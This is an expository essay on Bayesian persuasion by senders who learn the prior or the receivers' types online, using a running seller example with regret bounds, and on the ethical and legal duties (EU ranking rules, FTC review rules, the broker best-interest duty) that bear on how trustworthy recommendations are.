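### Customers with unknown payoffs

Castiglioni and colleagues drop the earlier assumption that the sender knows what the receiver wants. Their sender knows the prior, but the receiver can be any of several types with different payoffs, and an adversary fixes the sequence of types in advance. A single recommendation no longer suits every type, so each message is in effect a menu with one action for each type. With 30 types and two actions, there are more than a billion possible menus.

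The hardness result holds even if the sender knows that all the types are equally likely. For every α in [0, 1), it is NP-hard to find a scheme whose expected payoff is within α of the best. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so even coming within 0.99 of the best is hard in the worst case. Castiglioni and colleagues deduce that no algorithm with polynomial running time per round can bring the sender's average regret down to any such α, unless every problem in NP has an efficient randomised solution, which few computer scientists expect.

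A sender with unlimited computing time can still learn. Castiglioni and colleagues show that a finite list of schemes always contains an optimal one. The length of the list grows exponentially with the number of states but only polynomially with the numbers of types and actions, so the hardness doesn't affect a seller with two quality levels, however many types of customer there are. If the sender learns each receiver's type after the round, total regret over T rounds grows as √T. If the sender sees only the receiver's action, Castiglioni and colleagues obtain a bound of order T^(4/5). *Optimal Rates and Efficient Algorithms for Online Bayesian Persuasion* (Bernasconi, Celli and colleagues, 2023) reduces this to √T up to logarithmic factors.

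Asking receivers for their type can make the problem tractable again. In *Bayesian Persuasion Meets Mechanism Design* (2022), the sender commits to a menu with one scheme for each type, and the receiver reports a type before getting a recommendation. The sender designs the menu so that receivers have no reason to misreport, and no longer needs one message that works for every type. This is practical for a platform that can ask users about their preferences, but less so for a seller who doesn't hear from customers before they buy.

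### Learning the prior while persuading

Zu and colleagues make the opposite assumption, that the sender knows the receivers' payoffs but not the prior. The receivers don't know the prior either. In each round the sender chooses a scheme, sees the state and recommends an action. The sender's regret is

T × (best average payoff with the prior known) − (total payoff received).

The seller's regret is 2T/3 minus the number of sales. This calculation counts every "buy" recommendation as a sale, so it is meaningful only if customers follow the advice. A seller who recommended everything would appear to have negative regret even if customers ignored the recommendations.

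Zu and colleagues therefore require the algorithm to be β-persuasive. Whatever the true prior, within the set the sender initially considers possible, the algorithm must satisfy

P(the scheme is persuasive under the true prior in every one of the T rounds) ≥ 1 − β.

They also value the condition because it protects receivers who can't judge the advice themselves. An honest seller satisfies it with β = 0 but has a regret of T/3, which grows in proportion to T.

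Their algorithm, Robustness Against Ignorance, starts close to honesty and becomes bolder as the evidence accumulates. In each round, it does the following:

1. It estimates the prior from the frequencies of past states.
2. It treats every prior within a distance ε of that estimate as a candidate, where the distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities.
3. Among the schemes that are persuasive for every candidate, it picks the one that earns most under the estimate.
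4. It draws a recommendation from that scheme for the state that has occurred, then adds the state to its data.

In round t the distance is √(|Ω|/t) × (1 + √(Φ log T)), capped at 2, where |Ω| is the number of states and Φ sets the level of caution. If Φ is above 20, β is at most 1/√T. Each round again requires only a linear program of manageable size, because the persuasiveness condition needs to be checked only at the corners of the candidate set, and there are at most |Ω|(|Ω| − 1) of them. The condition is linear in the prior as well as in the scheme, so a scheme that satisfies it at every corner satisfies it throughout the set.

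The seller needs to consider only the lowest share of high-quality goods that the evidence allows. Suppose that share is 0.30, and let q be the share of low-quality goods that the seller recommends. A "buy" is persuasive at that prior only if 0.30 − 0.70q ≥ 0, so q can be at most 3/7. If the true share is 1/3, the seller then sells 1/3 + 2/3 × 3/7 ≈ 0.619 of the goods, instead of the 0.667 it could sell if it knew the true share. A customer who knew the true share would think a recommended good was high-quality with probability 7/13, or about 0.54, slightly above the 1/2 she needs to buy.

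| Lowest share of high-quality goods considered possible | Low-quality goods recommended | Sales per good when the true share is 1/3 | Loss per good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0 |
| 0.32 | 0.471 | 0.647 | 0.020 |
| 0.30 | 0.429 | 0.619 | 0.048 |
| 0.25 | 0.333 | 0.556 | 0.111 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

With a million goods, Φ = 20 and observed frequencies that stay close to 1/3, the seller is honest for about the first 1,400 goods. The lowest candidate reaches 0.30 after about 140,000. The seller loses roughly 34,000 of the 667,000 sales it would have made had it known the prior, while a seller who is always honest loses 333,000. The chance that even one of the million recommendations came from an unpersuasive scheme is at most one in a thousand.

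### The price of caution

Zu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the algorithm's regret is of order √(T log T), so the average loss per round tends to zero. The result needs two conditions. First, the beliefs at which each action is best for the receiver must include a ball of some radius D > 0, using the same distance as before. Second, every state must have at least some minimum probability p₀ under every prior that the sender initially considers possible. The seller example meets the first condition with D = 1/2, because buying is best for all beliefs from 1/2 to 1 and not buying is best from 0 to 1/2.

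If an action is best at only one exact belief, a sender with even the slightest doubt about the prior can recommend it persuasively only by luck. Zu and colleagues give an example that violates the first condition, in which the loss from robustness stays constant however small the set of candidate priors becomes. Regret then grows in proportion to T.

Under the two conditions, robustness reduces the sender's payoff by at most 4ε/(p₀²D) per round, so halving the size of the candidate set halves this bound. The proof starts from the best scheme for a known prior, which may leave the receiver's beliefs on the edge of the region where she accepts the advice. It then moves each of these beliefs slightly towards the middle of its region. If the prior was wrong by ε, each belief shifts by at most 2ε/p₀, so a move proportional to ε is enough to keep her accepting the advice. The new beliefs may no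 longer average to the prior, so the sender occasionally reveals the state outright to correct this. Both the move and the occasional disclosure reduce the sender's payoff by an amount proportional to ε.

The remaining step is to sum over the rounds. The distance ε shrinks like 1/√t, and the sum of 1/√t over T rounds is at most 2√T. The factor √(log T) comes from guarding against an error in any round. The theorem's constants are very pessimistic. With p₀ = 0.2 and a million goods, its bound on the seller's loss is over 90 million sales, so the theorem is informative about the rate of learning but not about the size of the loss.

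No β-persuasive algorithm can do much better in general. Zu and colleagues construct a case with three states and five actions in which the sender wants the receiver to take either of two actions, each of which is best for the receiver only in a narrow range of beliefs. If the sender knows the prior, it can always get the receiver to take one of them. But a sample of T states cannot reliably separate priors that differ by less than about 1/√T, so a cautious sender has to make recommendations that the receiver would accept under all of those priors. This adds about 1/√T of regret per round, or about √T in total. For large enough T, regret is at least √T/(32Dp₀) with probability at least 1/2 − 2β.

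Zu and colleagues also consider algorithms that restrict only the expected number of unpersuasive rounds. In the same example, either that number or the regret from the persuasive rounds must still grow at least as fast as √T. Their results are consistent with Dughmi and Xu's impossibility theorem because they allow a small probability of failure and their regularity conditions exclude the awkward cases. If the receivers' types are also unknown, the upper bound on regret still holds, but the linear programs become exponentially large.

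### Learning from refusals

A sender can sometimes learn faster from the receiver's choices than from the states. In Li and Lin (2025), *Learning to Design Information*, the sender knows the true prior but not what a returning receiver believes it to be. The paper's example is a company that sells access to a language model and advises the customer whether to continue with a request. The company charges by the amount of text processed, so it wants her to continue even when the model is unlikely to succeed.

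The algorithm uses binary search to estimate a customer's belief about quality. For example, the seller could offer a scheme that she would accept only if she thought at least 35 percent of goods were high quality. Her response shows which side of 35 percent her belief is on, and the next scheme tests a point within the remaining range. Ten responses narrow the range by a factor of about a thousand. A returning customer might refuse a good offer to make the seller think she is sceptical, so the algorithm waits several periods before acting on her response. Because she cares less about later payoffs, a long enough delay leaves her little to gain from pretending. Once the estimate is accurate, the algorithm adds a safety margin to the scheme.

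Li and Lin achieve regret of order log² T. For a million rounds, log² T is about 190 and √T is 1,000, although the constants also matter. Their problem differs from that of Zu and colleagues, and their algorithm learns partly by testing schemes that the receiver may reject, so the result does not contradict Zu and colleagues' lower bound. A seller who insisted on being persuasive from the first round could not run these tests.

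Two papers study other things that a sender might not know about the receiver. In *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026), the sender doesn't know how strong the receiver's bias is, and so doesn't know how convincing a message must be. In the worst case, every learning strategy has regret of at least order log log T, a bound that grows extremely slowly. In *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026), the receiver has her own evidence about the state, and the sender doesn't know its quality. The sender is therefore uncertain both about which schemes are persuasive and about what each would earn. In *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (2025), the receiver instead has to learn the scheme from experience.

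### When recommendations change what happens next

A ride-hailing platform that persuades a driver to cross town also changes where drivers will be available later. *Sequential Information Design* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) models such cases as Markov persuasion processes. In each situation, the sender sees some private information and advises a new receiver, who cares only about her own immediate payoff. Her action and the private information affect which situation comes next. A sender who knows how the process works does best by considering only schemes the current receiver would accept and choosing the one that maximizes the sender's immediate payoff plus the value of the next situation.

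A sender who is still learning must explore unfamiliar situations while staying persuasive, and these needs conflict. The algorithm of Wu and colleagues uses optimistic estimates of future payoffs to encourage exploration and cautious estimates of the prior to keep its recommendations persuasive. They remain so with high probability, and the algorithm's regret grows like √T, up to logarithmic factors.

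The algorithm relies on knowing the receivers' payoffs. Bacchiocchi, Stradi and colleagues (2024), in *Markov Persuasion Processes*, object that a streaming platform does not know its users' private tastes, and that the regret bound of Wu and colleagues can become exponentially large when some action is best for receivers only under a small range of policies. Their own sender starts without knowing the priors, the payoffs or how one situation leads to another. Such a sender cannot be persuasive in every episode. Zu and colleagues' seller can always make an honest recommendation when in doubt, because the seller knows which action is best for the customer in each state. A sender who doesn't know the receivers' payoffs cannot tell which recommendation would be honest.

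In *Sequential Information Design*, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2022) find that a sender who knows the payoffs can face the same obstacle if the receiver makes several decisions and looks ahead. Suppose a customer must decide whether to pay a deposit before anyone has seen the goods, and the deposit is worth paying only if more than half of deliveries are good. A seller who does not know how often deliveries are good must still recommend something in the first round. Either recommendation would be bad advice for some rates of good deliveries, and the seller has no information about the delivery to disclose instead. Bernasconi and colleagues prove that, for some fixed probability below 1, no algorithm can guarantee with at least that probability that all its schemes will be persuasive.

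If the prior is known, an algorithm can find the best persuasive scheme for these decision problems in polynomial time. For an unknown prior, Bernasconi and colleagues replace the requirement that the scheme be persuasive with a limit on the receiver's regret, the total she loses by following the advice instead of her best alternative plan. If the sender can observe every random event after each round, including those that the receiver's choices made irrelevant, both sides' regret over T rounds grows at most like √T, up to logarithmic factors. The average loss from following the advice therefore approaches zero over time, but early receivers have no guarantee that following it won't harm them.

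The sender has a harder choice when it sees only the events that occur, because testing how receivers would fare under other choices means giving up some profitable recommendations. In the setting of Bacchiocchi and colleagues, the sender can choose any α between 1/2 and 1 and achieve regret of order T^α with a total violation of persuasiveness of order T^(1 − α/2), which they prove is the best possible trade-off. The choice of α determines how much of the loss from learning falls on the receivers. Ignoring constants and logarithms, over a million episodes the sender could lose 1,000 while receivers lose about 32,000, or each side could lose 10,000.

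## The ethical and legal case for keeping recommendations trustworthy

A seller whose customers follow every recommendation and never learn how other purchases turned out has no commercial reason to be careful, because it could recommend and sell every good. Zu and colleagues argue that a platform should still keep its recommendations persuasive when users don't know the prior, because the advice will then mostly be "in the receiver's best interests". *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025), which studies persuasion in ordinary language such as reference letters, makes a similar claim for a version of this constraint that covers richer messages.

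### What persuasiveness guarantees

The guarantee follows from the persuasiveness condition, under which a receiver who hears "do a" does at least as well with a as with any other action. Let a₀ be the action she would take without advice. Setting a′ = a₀ and adding up the conditions for all the recommendations gives

Σ μ(ω) × σ(a | ω) × u(ω, a) ≥ Σ μ(ω) × u(ω, a₀),

where the sum on the left runs over all states and recommendations, and the sum on the right over all states. The left side is her average payoff if she always follows the advice, and the right side is her average payoff if she never gets any. Following persuasive advice therefore never makes her worse off on average, even if she has no idea how the sender produces it.

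In the running example, it may not make her better off either, because the seller's best persuasive scheme leaves her with an average surplus of 0, the same as with no advice.

| Standard the seller keeps to | Goods that get a "buy" | Seller earns | Trusting customer's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | all | 1 | −1/3 |
| Persuasive (the seller's best scheme) | high-quality goods and half of low-quality ones | 2/3 | 0 |
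| Honest | high-quality goods only | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Persuasiveness protects a trusting customer from losing 1/3 per good, but she needs honesty to gain anything. A recommendation is honest here if the sender believes it to be true in the sense in which the receiver will take it. (This sense is narrower than Best and Quigley's.)

Honest advice may not be the best advice for the customer. In the example it is, because she can only buy this good or nothing. Suppose that another shop sells an identical item for 1.50, and that only the seller knows this. The seller can still honestly say "This one is worth the price" about a high-quality good, but a customer who acts on it gains 1 instead of the 1.50 she would have gained at the other shop. If the seller gave her the best advice, she would buy every high-quality good from the other shop. Her average surplus would rise to 1/2, and the seller would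 earn nothing.

The guarantee is also an average over different people. A regular customer who buys hundreds of goods can expect her gains to make up for her losses, but a short-run customer buys once, and somebody else gets the gain that offsets her loss. The guarantee doesn't cover customers whose payoffs differ from those the seller assumed, either. If a low-quality good is worth only 0.50 to one customer, she loses 1.50 by buying it. An honest seller would do her no harm, but each "buy" under the 2/3 scheme costs her 0.25 on average. She would refuse if she understood the scheme, but a trusting customer wouldn't know to refuse.

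### Whether the seller could defend the scheme in public

In *Lying* (1978), the philosopher Sissela Bok asks whether a liar could justify the lie to reasonable people in public, including the people it would deceive. Bok doesn't think a private justification is enough, since liars judge their own excuses leniently. WWURA's *Lying*, a short review of the book, highlights Bok's point that liars want to be free riders, who enjoy the benefits of lying without the risk of being lied to. This description fits a seller who secretly recommends everything, because the lies work only while customers have some reason to think recommendations are informative.

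Immanuel Kant proposed a test of this kind in 1795. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on publicity, he held that actions affecting other people's rights are wrong if the principle behind them is incompatible with publicity. A plan to recommend every good fails this test, because customers who knew about it would ignore the advice. The 2/3 scheme passes because customers who know about it still buy. Persuasiveness is in effect a formal version of Kant's test, applied to a receiver who knows the prior and her own payoffs.

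Passing the test does not prove that a scheme is right, though. Kant warned against that conclusion, because someone with overwhelming power has no need to hide their plans. Similarly, a seller with no competitors can announce the 2/3 scheme without losing any sales.

Bok's test is harder to pass because people have to accept the practice as justified, not just go along with it. A customer could reasonably object to the 2/3 scheme because honesty would give her 1/3 and still leave the seller with 1/3.

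Sellers can defend exaggeration as necessary to stay in business only where they cannot charge for advice. Suppose it costs 0.40 to inspect each good. An honest seller who gave free advice would lose money and close down, while one who recommended one low-quality good in ten would break even and give each customer an average surplus of 0.27. Customers might well accept that much exaggeration if the alternative were no advice. But if the seller could charge about 0.07 for honest advice, it would break even and customers would get the same surplus without the exaggeration.

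A seller could also deny that the 2/3 scheme involves lying. Bok defines a lie as any intentionally deceptive message that someone states. *Sissela Bok Lying* (1982), a critical notice of the book, objects that this definition is no use to anyone who, like Bok, thinks that true statements can also deceive. Whether the seller's recommendation deceives customers depends on what they take "buy" to mean. A customer who knows the scheme correctly takes it to mean that the good has an even chance of being high-quality, but one who takes it for the seller's sincere opinion of the good is deceived. The argument from publicity therefore supports persuasive recommendations if the seller explains the scheme, and honest ones if customers are unlikely to understand the explanation.

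### Whether the seller is manipulating anyone

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantially revised in March 2026) sorts most accounts of manipulation into three groups: influence that bypasses reason, trickery, and pressure. In its simplest form, the idea of bypassing reason doesn't apply to a Bayesian customer, who reasons correctly from what the seller tells her. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum offer a more relevant version, which defines manipulation as hidden influence that people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. The seller's scheme is a hidden influence on a customer who doesn't know it but not on one who does, so their account supports a persuasive scheme that the seller makes public.

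According to the encyclopedia, nagging and guilt trips are usually obvious to the target and still count as manipulation. An open scheme could therefore be manipulative for some reason other than secrecy. On the trickery account, as Klenk describes it in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, a manipulator tries to make people break what the manipulator regards as the norms of belief, desire or emotion. The announced 2/3 scheme isn't manipulative on this account either, because the customer ends up with the belief that Bayes' rule prescribes.

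Klenk rejects the trickery account and has argued elsewhere that manipulators are people who don't care whether their influence reveals good reasons to the target. The 2/3 scheme looks worse by that standard, because the seller knows which goods are bad and tosses a coin to decide which of them to recommend, purely to increase sales. Klenk's view thus supports honesty even when customers know the scheme.

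Robert Arrington, cited in the encyclopedia, argued in 1982 that advertising very seldom manipulates people or undermines their autonomy. A seller could add that everyone expects sellers to exaggerate, but customers would also need a fair idea of how much sellers exaggerate to judge whether a "buy" recommendation was worth following.

A platform has to put something at the top of the list, so it will influence users whatever it does. This gives it another possible defence, but does not justify ranking products by the commission they bring in. The encyclopedia has a counterexample to a similar defence of nudges. A man on a crowded subway car is bound to bump into other passengers, but this does not entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door on purpose.

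### What a sender owes to people it invites to rely on it

T. M. Scanlon argues in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that people must take due care not to create false expectations about their own conduct when others could lose significantly by relying on them. This applies to a seller who invites customers to trust its recommendations. If the seller cheats on the coin toss, it disappoints an expectation it created, whether or not anyone finds out.

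On this argument, what a seller owes customers depends on what the seller has led them to expect. A seller who has explained the 2/3 scheme owes them a fair coin toss. A seller who advertises "expert picks" leads them to believe that an expert thinks each product is worth buying, and so owes them honesty. An adviser who promises to look after a client's interests must give the advice that is best for the client.

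A sender can avoid the duty by telling people not to rely on the advice, as English law accepted in *Hedley Byrne v. Heller* (1964). An advertising agency lost more than £17,000 after relying on a bank's reference for one of the agency's clients. The House of Lords held that someone who gives advice can owe a duty of care even without a contract, but the agency recovered nothing because the bank had given the reference "without responsibility". A seller can use a similar disclaimer, but customers who take it seriously have less reason to follow the recommendation.

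These arguments give a seller reasons to keep to a scheme when nobody is checking, but they do not help a customer tell whether her seller accepts them. A conscientious seller is like a sender in Pei's model with a high cost of lying, which receivers cannot observe. Customers can be more confident if they know the seller also faces a legal penalty.

### EU rules on explaining rankings

Three European laws require platforms to explain how they rank or recommend products. Regulation 2019/1150, which has applied since July 2020, protects businesses that sell through online marketplaces. Marketplaces must tell these businesses the main parameters that determine their ranking, the reasons for the relative importance of those parameters, and how payment can affect the ranking. They do not have to disclose their algorithms.

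The EU may repeal this regulation. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), dated 19 November, accompanied the Digital Omnibus, a proposal that would do so. Kennedys' *Repeals effected by the Digital Omnibus Regulation proposal* notes that the Commission presents the repeals as consolidation rather than a withdrawal of protections. The repeal was still only a possibility in March 2026, when Göhsl (2026), in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus*, pointed out that the Digital Markets Act relies on the regulation for some definitions and would have to be renegotiated first. The regulation's duties remain in force unless the European Parliament and the Council adopt the repeal.

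Article 27 of the Digital Services Act, which has applied to platforms generally since February 2024, requires platforms to give users similar information. All but small platforms must state in plain language the main parameters of their recommender systems and any options users have for changing them. The largest platforms must also pay for an independent audit every year, and a company that breaches the Act can be fined up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

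Since May 2022, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has required marketplaces that let consumers search different traders' offers to tell those consumers the main ranking parameters. The directive also bans search results that contain advertisements or paid placements without clearly disclosing them.

These rules make part of the signalling scheme known, but not how often a seller recommends low-quality goods, which matters most to the customer in the running example. A seller that recommends 50 percent of its low-quality goods and one that recommends 60 percent could both truthfully say that their recommendations depend mainly on quality and then on profit margin. A 2002 US rule on brokers' research came closer to what a customer needs by making firms publish the share of their ratings that were "buy".

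Disclosure partly binds a platform, because regulators can punish it for a false description. A platform that says payment has no effect on its rankings takes a risk if it sells the top position. But disclosure falls well short of commitment in the model's sense, because the platform can change its system and publish a new description, and many different schemes fit the same description.

A law could instead regulate how informative the scheme must be. *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals* (2025) models legal disclosure requirements as a lower bound on informativeness, where the receiver sees which scheme the sender has chosen. Suppose the law required the seller's scheme to be at least as informative as one that recommends every high-quality good and a quarter of low-quality ones. The seller could then earn at most 1/2 per good, and the customer would get at least 1/6. None of the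 three European laws sets such a minimum.

### Laws against deception

Laws against deception cover false or misleading statements, whatever scheme the seller uses. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits presentations that are likely to deceive the average consumer and affect her decision, even if every fact in them is correct. But it allows the "common and legitimate" advertising practice of exaggeration that nobody is meant to take literally. This exception may well cover a bare "buy", but it would not cover "our tests found no defects".

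In the United States, Section 5(a) of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, said in a 1983 policy statement that a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers, acting reasonably, about a point that matters to their decision. A seller who promised to recommend only high-quality goods and then recommended others would clearly be at legal risk. A case against a seller who announced the 2/3 scheme and cheated on tails would be harder to prove, because a random rule is difficult to check. Deception law therefore makes a promise of honesty more credible than a promise to exaggerate by exactly the right amount.

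The FTC's 2024 rule on reviews protects the record that customers use to judge a seller. The FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025), a letter for companies suspected of violations, states that the rule took full effect on 21 October 2024 and allows the agency to seek civil penalties. The rule bans fake reviews, including reviews that misrepresent the writer's experience. BCLP's *Early Reviews Are In* (2026) adds that a business may not present a website it controls as an independent source of reviews or rankings.

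The rule bans only some ways of suppressing reviews. According to Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026), these are groundless legal threats, intimidation, false accusations, and claims that a display of reviews is complete when the business has withheld low ratings. The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation. If one fake review in a thousand led to that penalty, the expected penalty would be about $53 per fake review, so the rule would deter only fakes that earned less than that. As in the models of weak institutions, patchy enforcement can still support persuasion, but only if customers know that the law binds sellers often enough.

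Enforcement of the rule started slowly. Arnold & Porter's *FTC Issues Warning Letters Over Consumer Review Rule* (2026) reports that the FTC sent warnings to ten companies in December 2025. In May 2026 the Department of Justice and the State of Illinois filed a complaint against Premium Home Service. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* (2026), the complaint alleges that the firm posed as a home repair business, employed no technicians and created fake listings with addresses near its customers' homes.

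Before the rule existed, the FTC used its general powers to act against hidden reviews. Fashion Nova, an online clothing retailer, automatically posted four- and five-star reviews and held back hundreds of thousands of lower ones. The company agreed to pay $4.2 million, and the FTC prohibited it from suppressing reviews. The FTC later sent refunds to customers.

The running example shows how much deleting bad reviews can hide. If a seller recommends every good to trusting customers, two thirds of accurate reviews will be bad. If the seller deletes three in four of the bad ones, only a third of the remaining reviews will be bad. That seller will then look better than one who follows the 2/3 scheme and deletes nothing, since half of the second seller's reviews will be bad.

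A larger case followed in November 2026, when the clothing retailer Shein agreed to pay $100 million over allegations that it had suppressed negative reviews, misrepresented delivery times and made deceptive claims about the origin of its cotton. The settlement would also bar Shein from blocking or removing negative reviews. *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it admits no liability and disagrees with parts of the agency's account. As of 3 December, a federal judge still had to sign the order, according to *Shopped at Shein?* (Hooke, 2026). Hooke puts Shein's 2025 revenue at $41.9 billion, so the payment is less than a day's sales. The ban on removing reviews may matter more to future customers, because it would make the reviews more useful for judging what Shein sells.

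Companies that collect reviews can also mislead customers. The FTC approved a final order against Sitejabber, a review platform that had misrepresented ratings and reviews by consumers who had not yet received what they ordered.

### Duties to give good advice

People who give financial advice have stricter legal duties. Since June 2020, the US Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation Best Interest has required brokers to act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend an investment, without putting their own interests first. Brokers need a reasonable basis for each recommendation and must consider reasonably available alternatives, but they don't have to find the best product on the market. The duty goes beyond honesty, so disclosing a conflict of interest is not enough to satisfy it.

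Investment advisers owe clients a broader fiduciary duty, which covers the whole relationship. In *SEC v. Capital Gains Research Bureau* (1963), the Supreme Court considered an adviser who bought shares shortly before recommending them to clients and sold them when the price rose. The Court held that the SEC did not have to prove intent to harm clients to obtain an order requiring the adviser to disclose the practice.

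If the seller in the running example owed its customers a best-interest duty, it could recommend only high-quality goods. The 2/3 scheme would be illegal even if customers knew about it, because the seller would knowingly recommend some goods that were bad for them. The duty can thus commit the seller in the model's sense, but to a scheme that the law has chosen and that earns the seller 1/3. This scheme is also easier to enforce than the 2/3 scheme because it involves no coin toss.

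Regulators judge a recommendation by whether the broker had a reasonable basis for it, given what the broker knew at the time, because an investment can lose money after careful advice or do well after careless advice. Brokers must keep records of the information they collected from the customer and gave to her, so inspectors can check how they arrived at their advice. The customer usually sees only how the investment performed, and she can infer very little from a single loss about whether her broker kept to the duty.

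## The first dispute: do receivers know enough to judge a recommendation?

The persuasiveness condition predicts what receivers will do only if they know their own payoffs, the prior and the scheme. Each assumption is defensible, since customers usually know what a working product is worth to them, both sides may have read the same statistics, and a company may publish its testing procedure. But a broker's customer who cannot tell bad luck from bad advice knows far less than the theory assumes, and a seller who is wrong about any of the three assumptions can lose every sale.

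### Customers with the wrong prior

Camara, Hartline and Johnsen (2020), in *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent*, see the common prior as a barrier to using this kind of theory in practice. A real designer is unlikely to know the true distribution, and other participants may not share the designer's beliefs about it.

Suppose customers believe that 25 percent of goods are of high quality when the true share is a third. The seller can then recommend at most a third of the low-quality goods instead of half, and earns 5/9, or about 0.56, instead of 0.67. Because of their pessimism, customers gain 1/9 per good, although they think they are breaking even.

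Optimism has the opposite effect. If customers believe that 40 percent of goods are high quality, the seller can recommend two thirds of low-quality goods and earn 7/9, which is more than the commitment payoff. Each customer then loses 1/9 on average. Advice that is persuasive under a customer's own prior can therefore harm her. It is guaranteed not to harm her only if it is persuasive under the true prior, as Zu and colleagues require of their algorithm.

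A customer's payoffs matter in the same way as her prior. Parakhonyak and Sobolev (2025), in *Persuasion without Priors*, combine the two into a single number that they call the receiver's optimism:

λ = β(1 − r) ÷ [r(1 − β)],

where β is her prior probability of high quality and r is the probability at which she becomes willing to buy. If λ is below 1, it is also the largest share of low-quality goods that the seller can recommend. A customer with β = 0.25 and r = 0.5 has a λ of 1/3. So does a customer who has the prior right but could gain 0.20 by shopping elsewhere, since she buys only if high quality has a probability of at least 0.6.

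### Hedging against beliefs the seller does not know

Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, study senders and receivers who start from different priors. If the seller knows the customer's prior, the calculation above is enough. Kosterina (2022), in *Persuasion with unknown beliefs*, studies a sender who doesn't know the receiver's prior. The sender knows only that the receiver gives each state at least 1 − a times its probability under some reference prior, so a larger a means the sender knows less. The sender then chooses the scheme with the highest worst-case payoff over all priors that meet this condition.

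With two states, the most pessimistic prior is the worst case under any scheme, so the seller designs for that prior, as in the algorithm of Zu and colleagues.

With more than two grades of quality, the worst prior depends on the scheme. Suppose that customers are sure a third of goods are worth 3 to them, but could believe anything about the rest. If the seller recommended goods worth 1 too freely, the worst customer would be one who thinks all the other goods are worth 1. The seller has to guard against every such suspicion at once. For a good worth v, less than the price of 2, the largest safe probability of a "buy" is

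0.5 ÷ (2 − v), or 1 if that is smaller.

The seller therefore recommends every good worth 1.50, half of those worth 1 and a quarter of those worth nothing. Kosterina calls this shape a hyperbola. A seller who knew and shared the customers' beliefs would instead use a cut-off, recommending every good above some value and none below it.

In Kosterina's courtroom example, a prosecutor who hedges because he does not know the judge's prior may sometimes get even completely innocent defendants convicted. This would never happen if the prosecutor and the judge shared a known prior. Receivers are still better off with a sender who is unsure of their prior than with one who knows it exactly, but increasing an unsure sender's uncertainty can hurt both sides.

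If nothing limits what customers might believe, planning for the worst case doesn't help the seller, because some customers could never be persuaded. Parakhonyak and Sobolev instead minimise the seller's largest possible regret, meaning the gap between what the seller earns and what it would have earned had it known λ. Recommending too many low-quality goods loses every sale, so it is a far worse mistake than recommending too few. To minimise this regret, the seller randomly draws the share of low-quality goods it will recommend from a suitable distribution and tells the customer the result. The table applies their formulas to a seller who knows that a third of goods are of high quality.

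| What the seller knows about λ | Average share of low-quality goods recommended | Largest possible regret per good |
|---|---|---|
| exactly 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| between 0.45 and 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| between 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| anything from 0 to 1 | 0.45 | 0.37 |

A little uncertainty makes the seller more truthful. In the second row, the seller picks 45 percent nine times in ten and risks a higher share the rest of the time. When the range is very wide, a cautious choice gives up too many sales, so the seller goes back to exaggerating more. In the last row, an honest seller's regret could be as high as 0.67.

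A seller with many similar customers can learn from their choices and eventually stop hedging. In *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers*, a sender who sees only the receivers' choices can keep total regret over T rounds to the order of T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors.

### Receivers who learn the prior

Camara and colleagues let both sides learn the prior. In their example, a drug company designs a trial for each new drug, and a regulator sees the design and the result before deciding whether to approve it. With a common prior of 1/3, the company's best trial wins approval for two thirds of drugs, as in the seller's case. Without a common prior, both sides have only the record of how earlier drugs turned out, which may follow no stable pattern.

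A regulator without a prior cannot maximise expected payoffs, so Camara and colleagues define rationality as low regret, meaning that in hindsight no simple rule would have done much better than the regulator's actual choices. They find the usual version of this requirement too weak, because a regulator who knows more than the company could waste that knowledge to punish the company for an early choice of trial, and still do as well as an uninformed regulator would. Whatever method the company uses, there is some regulator of this kind and some sequence of drugs that would leave the company with a lasting loss.

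Under the stronger requirement, low counterfactual internal regret, the regulator must make full use of any information that its decisions would reveal under other trial designs. The company then forecasts the quality of the next drug from the record and designs a trial that would persuade even a regulator that makes small mistakes. The company ignores past approvals, so the regulator cannot influence later trials by rejecting a good drug. If the regulator knows no more than the company, the company's average regret tends to zero. If the regulator may know more, part of the loss can be permanent.

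The general guarantee improves very slowly as the number of drugs, T, grows. With two quality levels and the best choice of settings, the bound on average regret shrinks roughly as T^(−1/24), so halving the bound takes about 17 million times as many drugs. The guarantee shows that a common prior isn't essential in the long run, but it is of little use to a company with a few dozen drugs.

### Customers who learn what "buy" means

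The regulator can read the trial design, but an online customer usually can't see the sender's signaling scheme. In *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion*, the receiver counts how often each message went with each state and treats those frequencies as the true ones. The sender loses more when there are many messages to learn about, and when a message leaves the receiver nearly indifferent between actions.

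The seller's 2/3 scheme is the worst case because it makes the customer exactly indifferent between buying and not buying. Suppose she follows a "buy" recommendation if at least half of the recommended goods in her record were of high quality. Under this scheme the true share is exactly half, so chance decides whether the share in her record falls just above or just below half.

| Low-quality goods recommended | Seller earns if she knows the scheme | With 20 recommended goods in her record | With 100 | With 1,000 |
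|---|---|---|---|---|
| one in two | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| 40 percent | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| one in four | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| none | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

With enough data, a scheme with some margin works, but the 2/3 scheme, which has none, still fails. The seller should be more honest when customers have seen less data.

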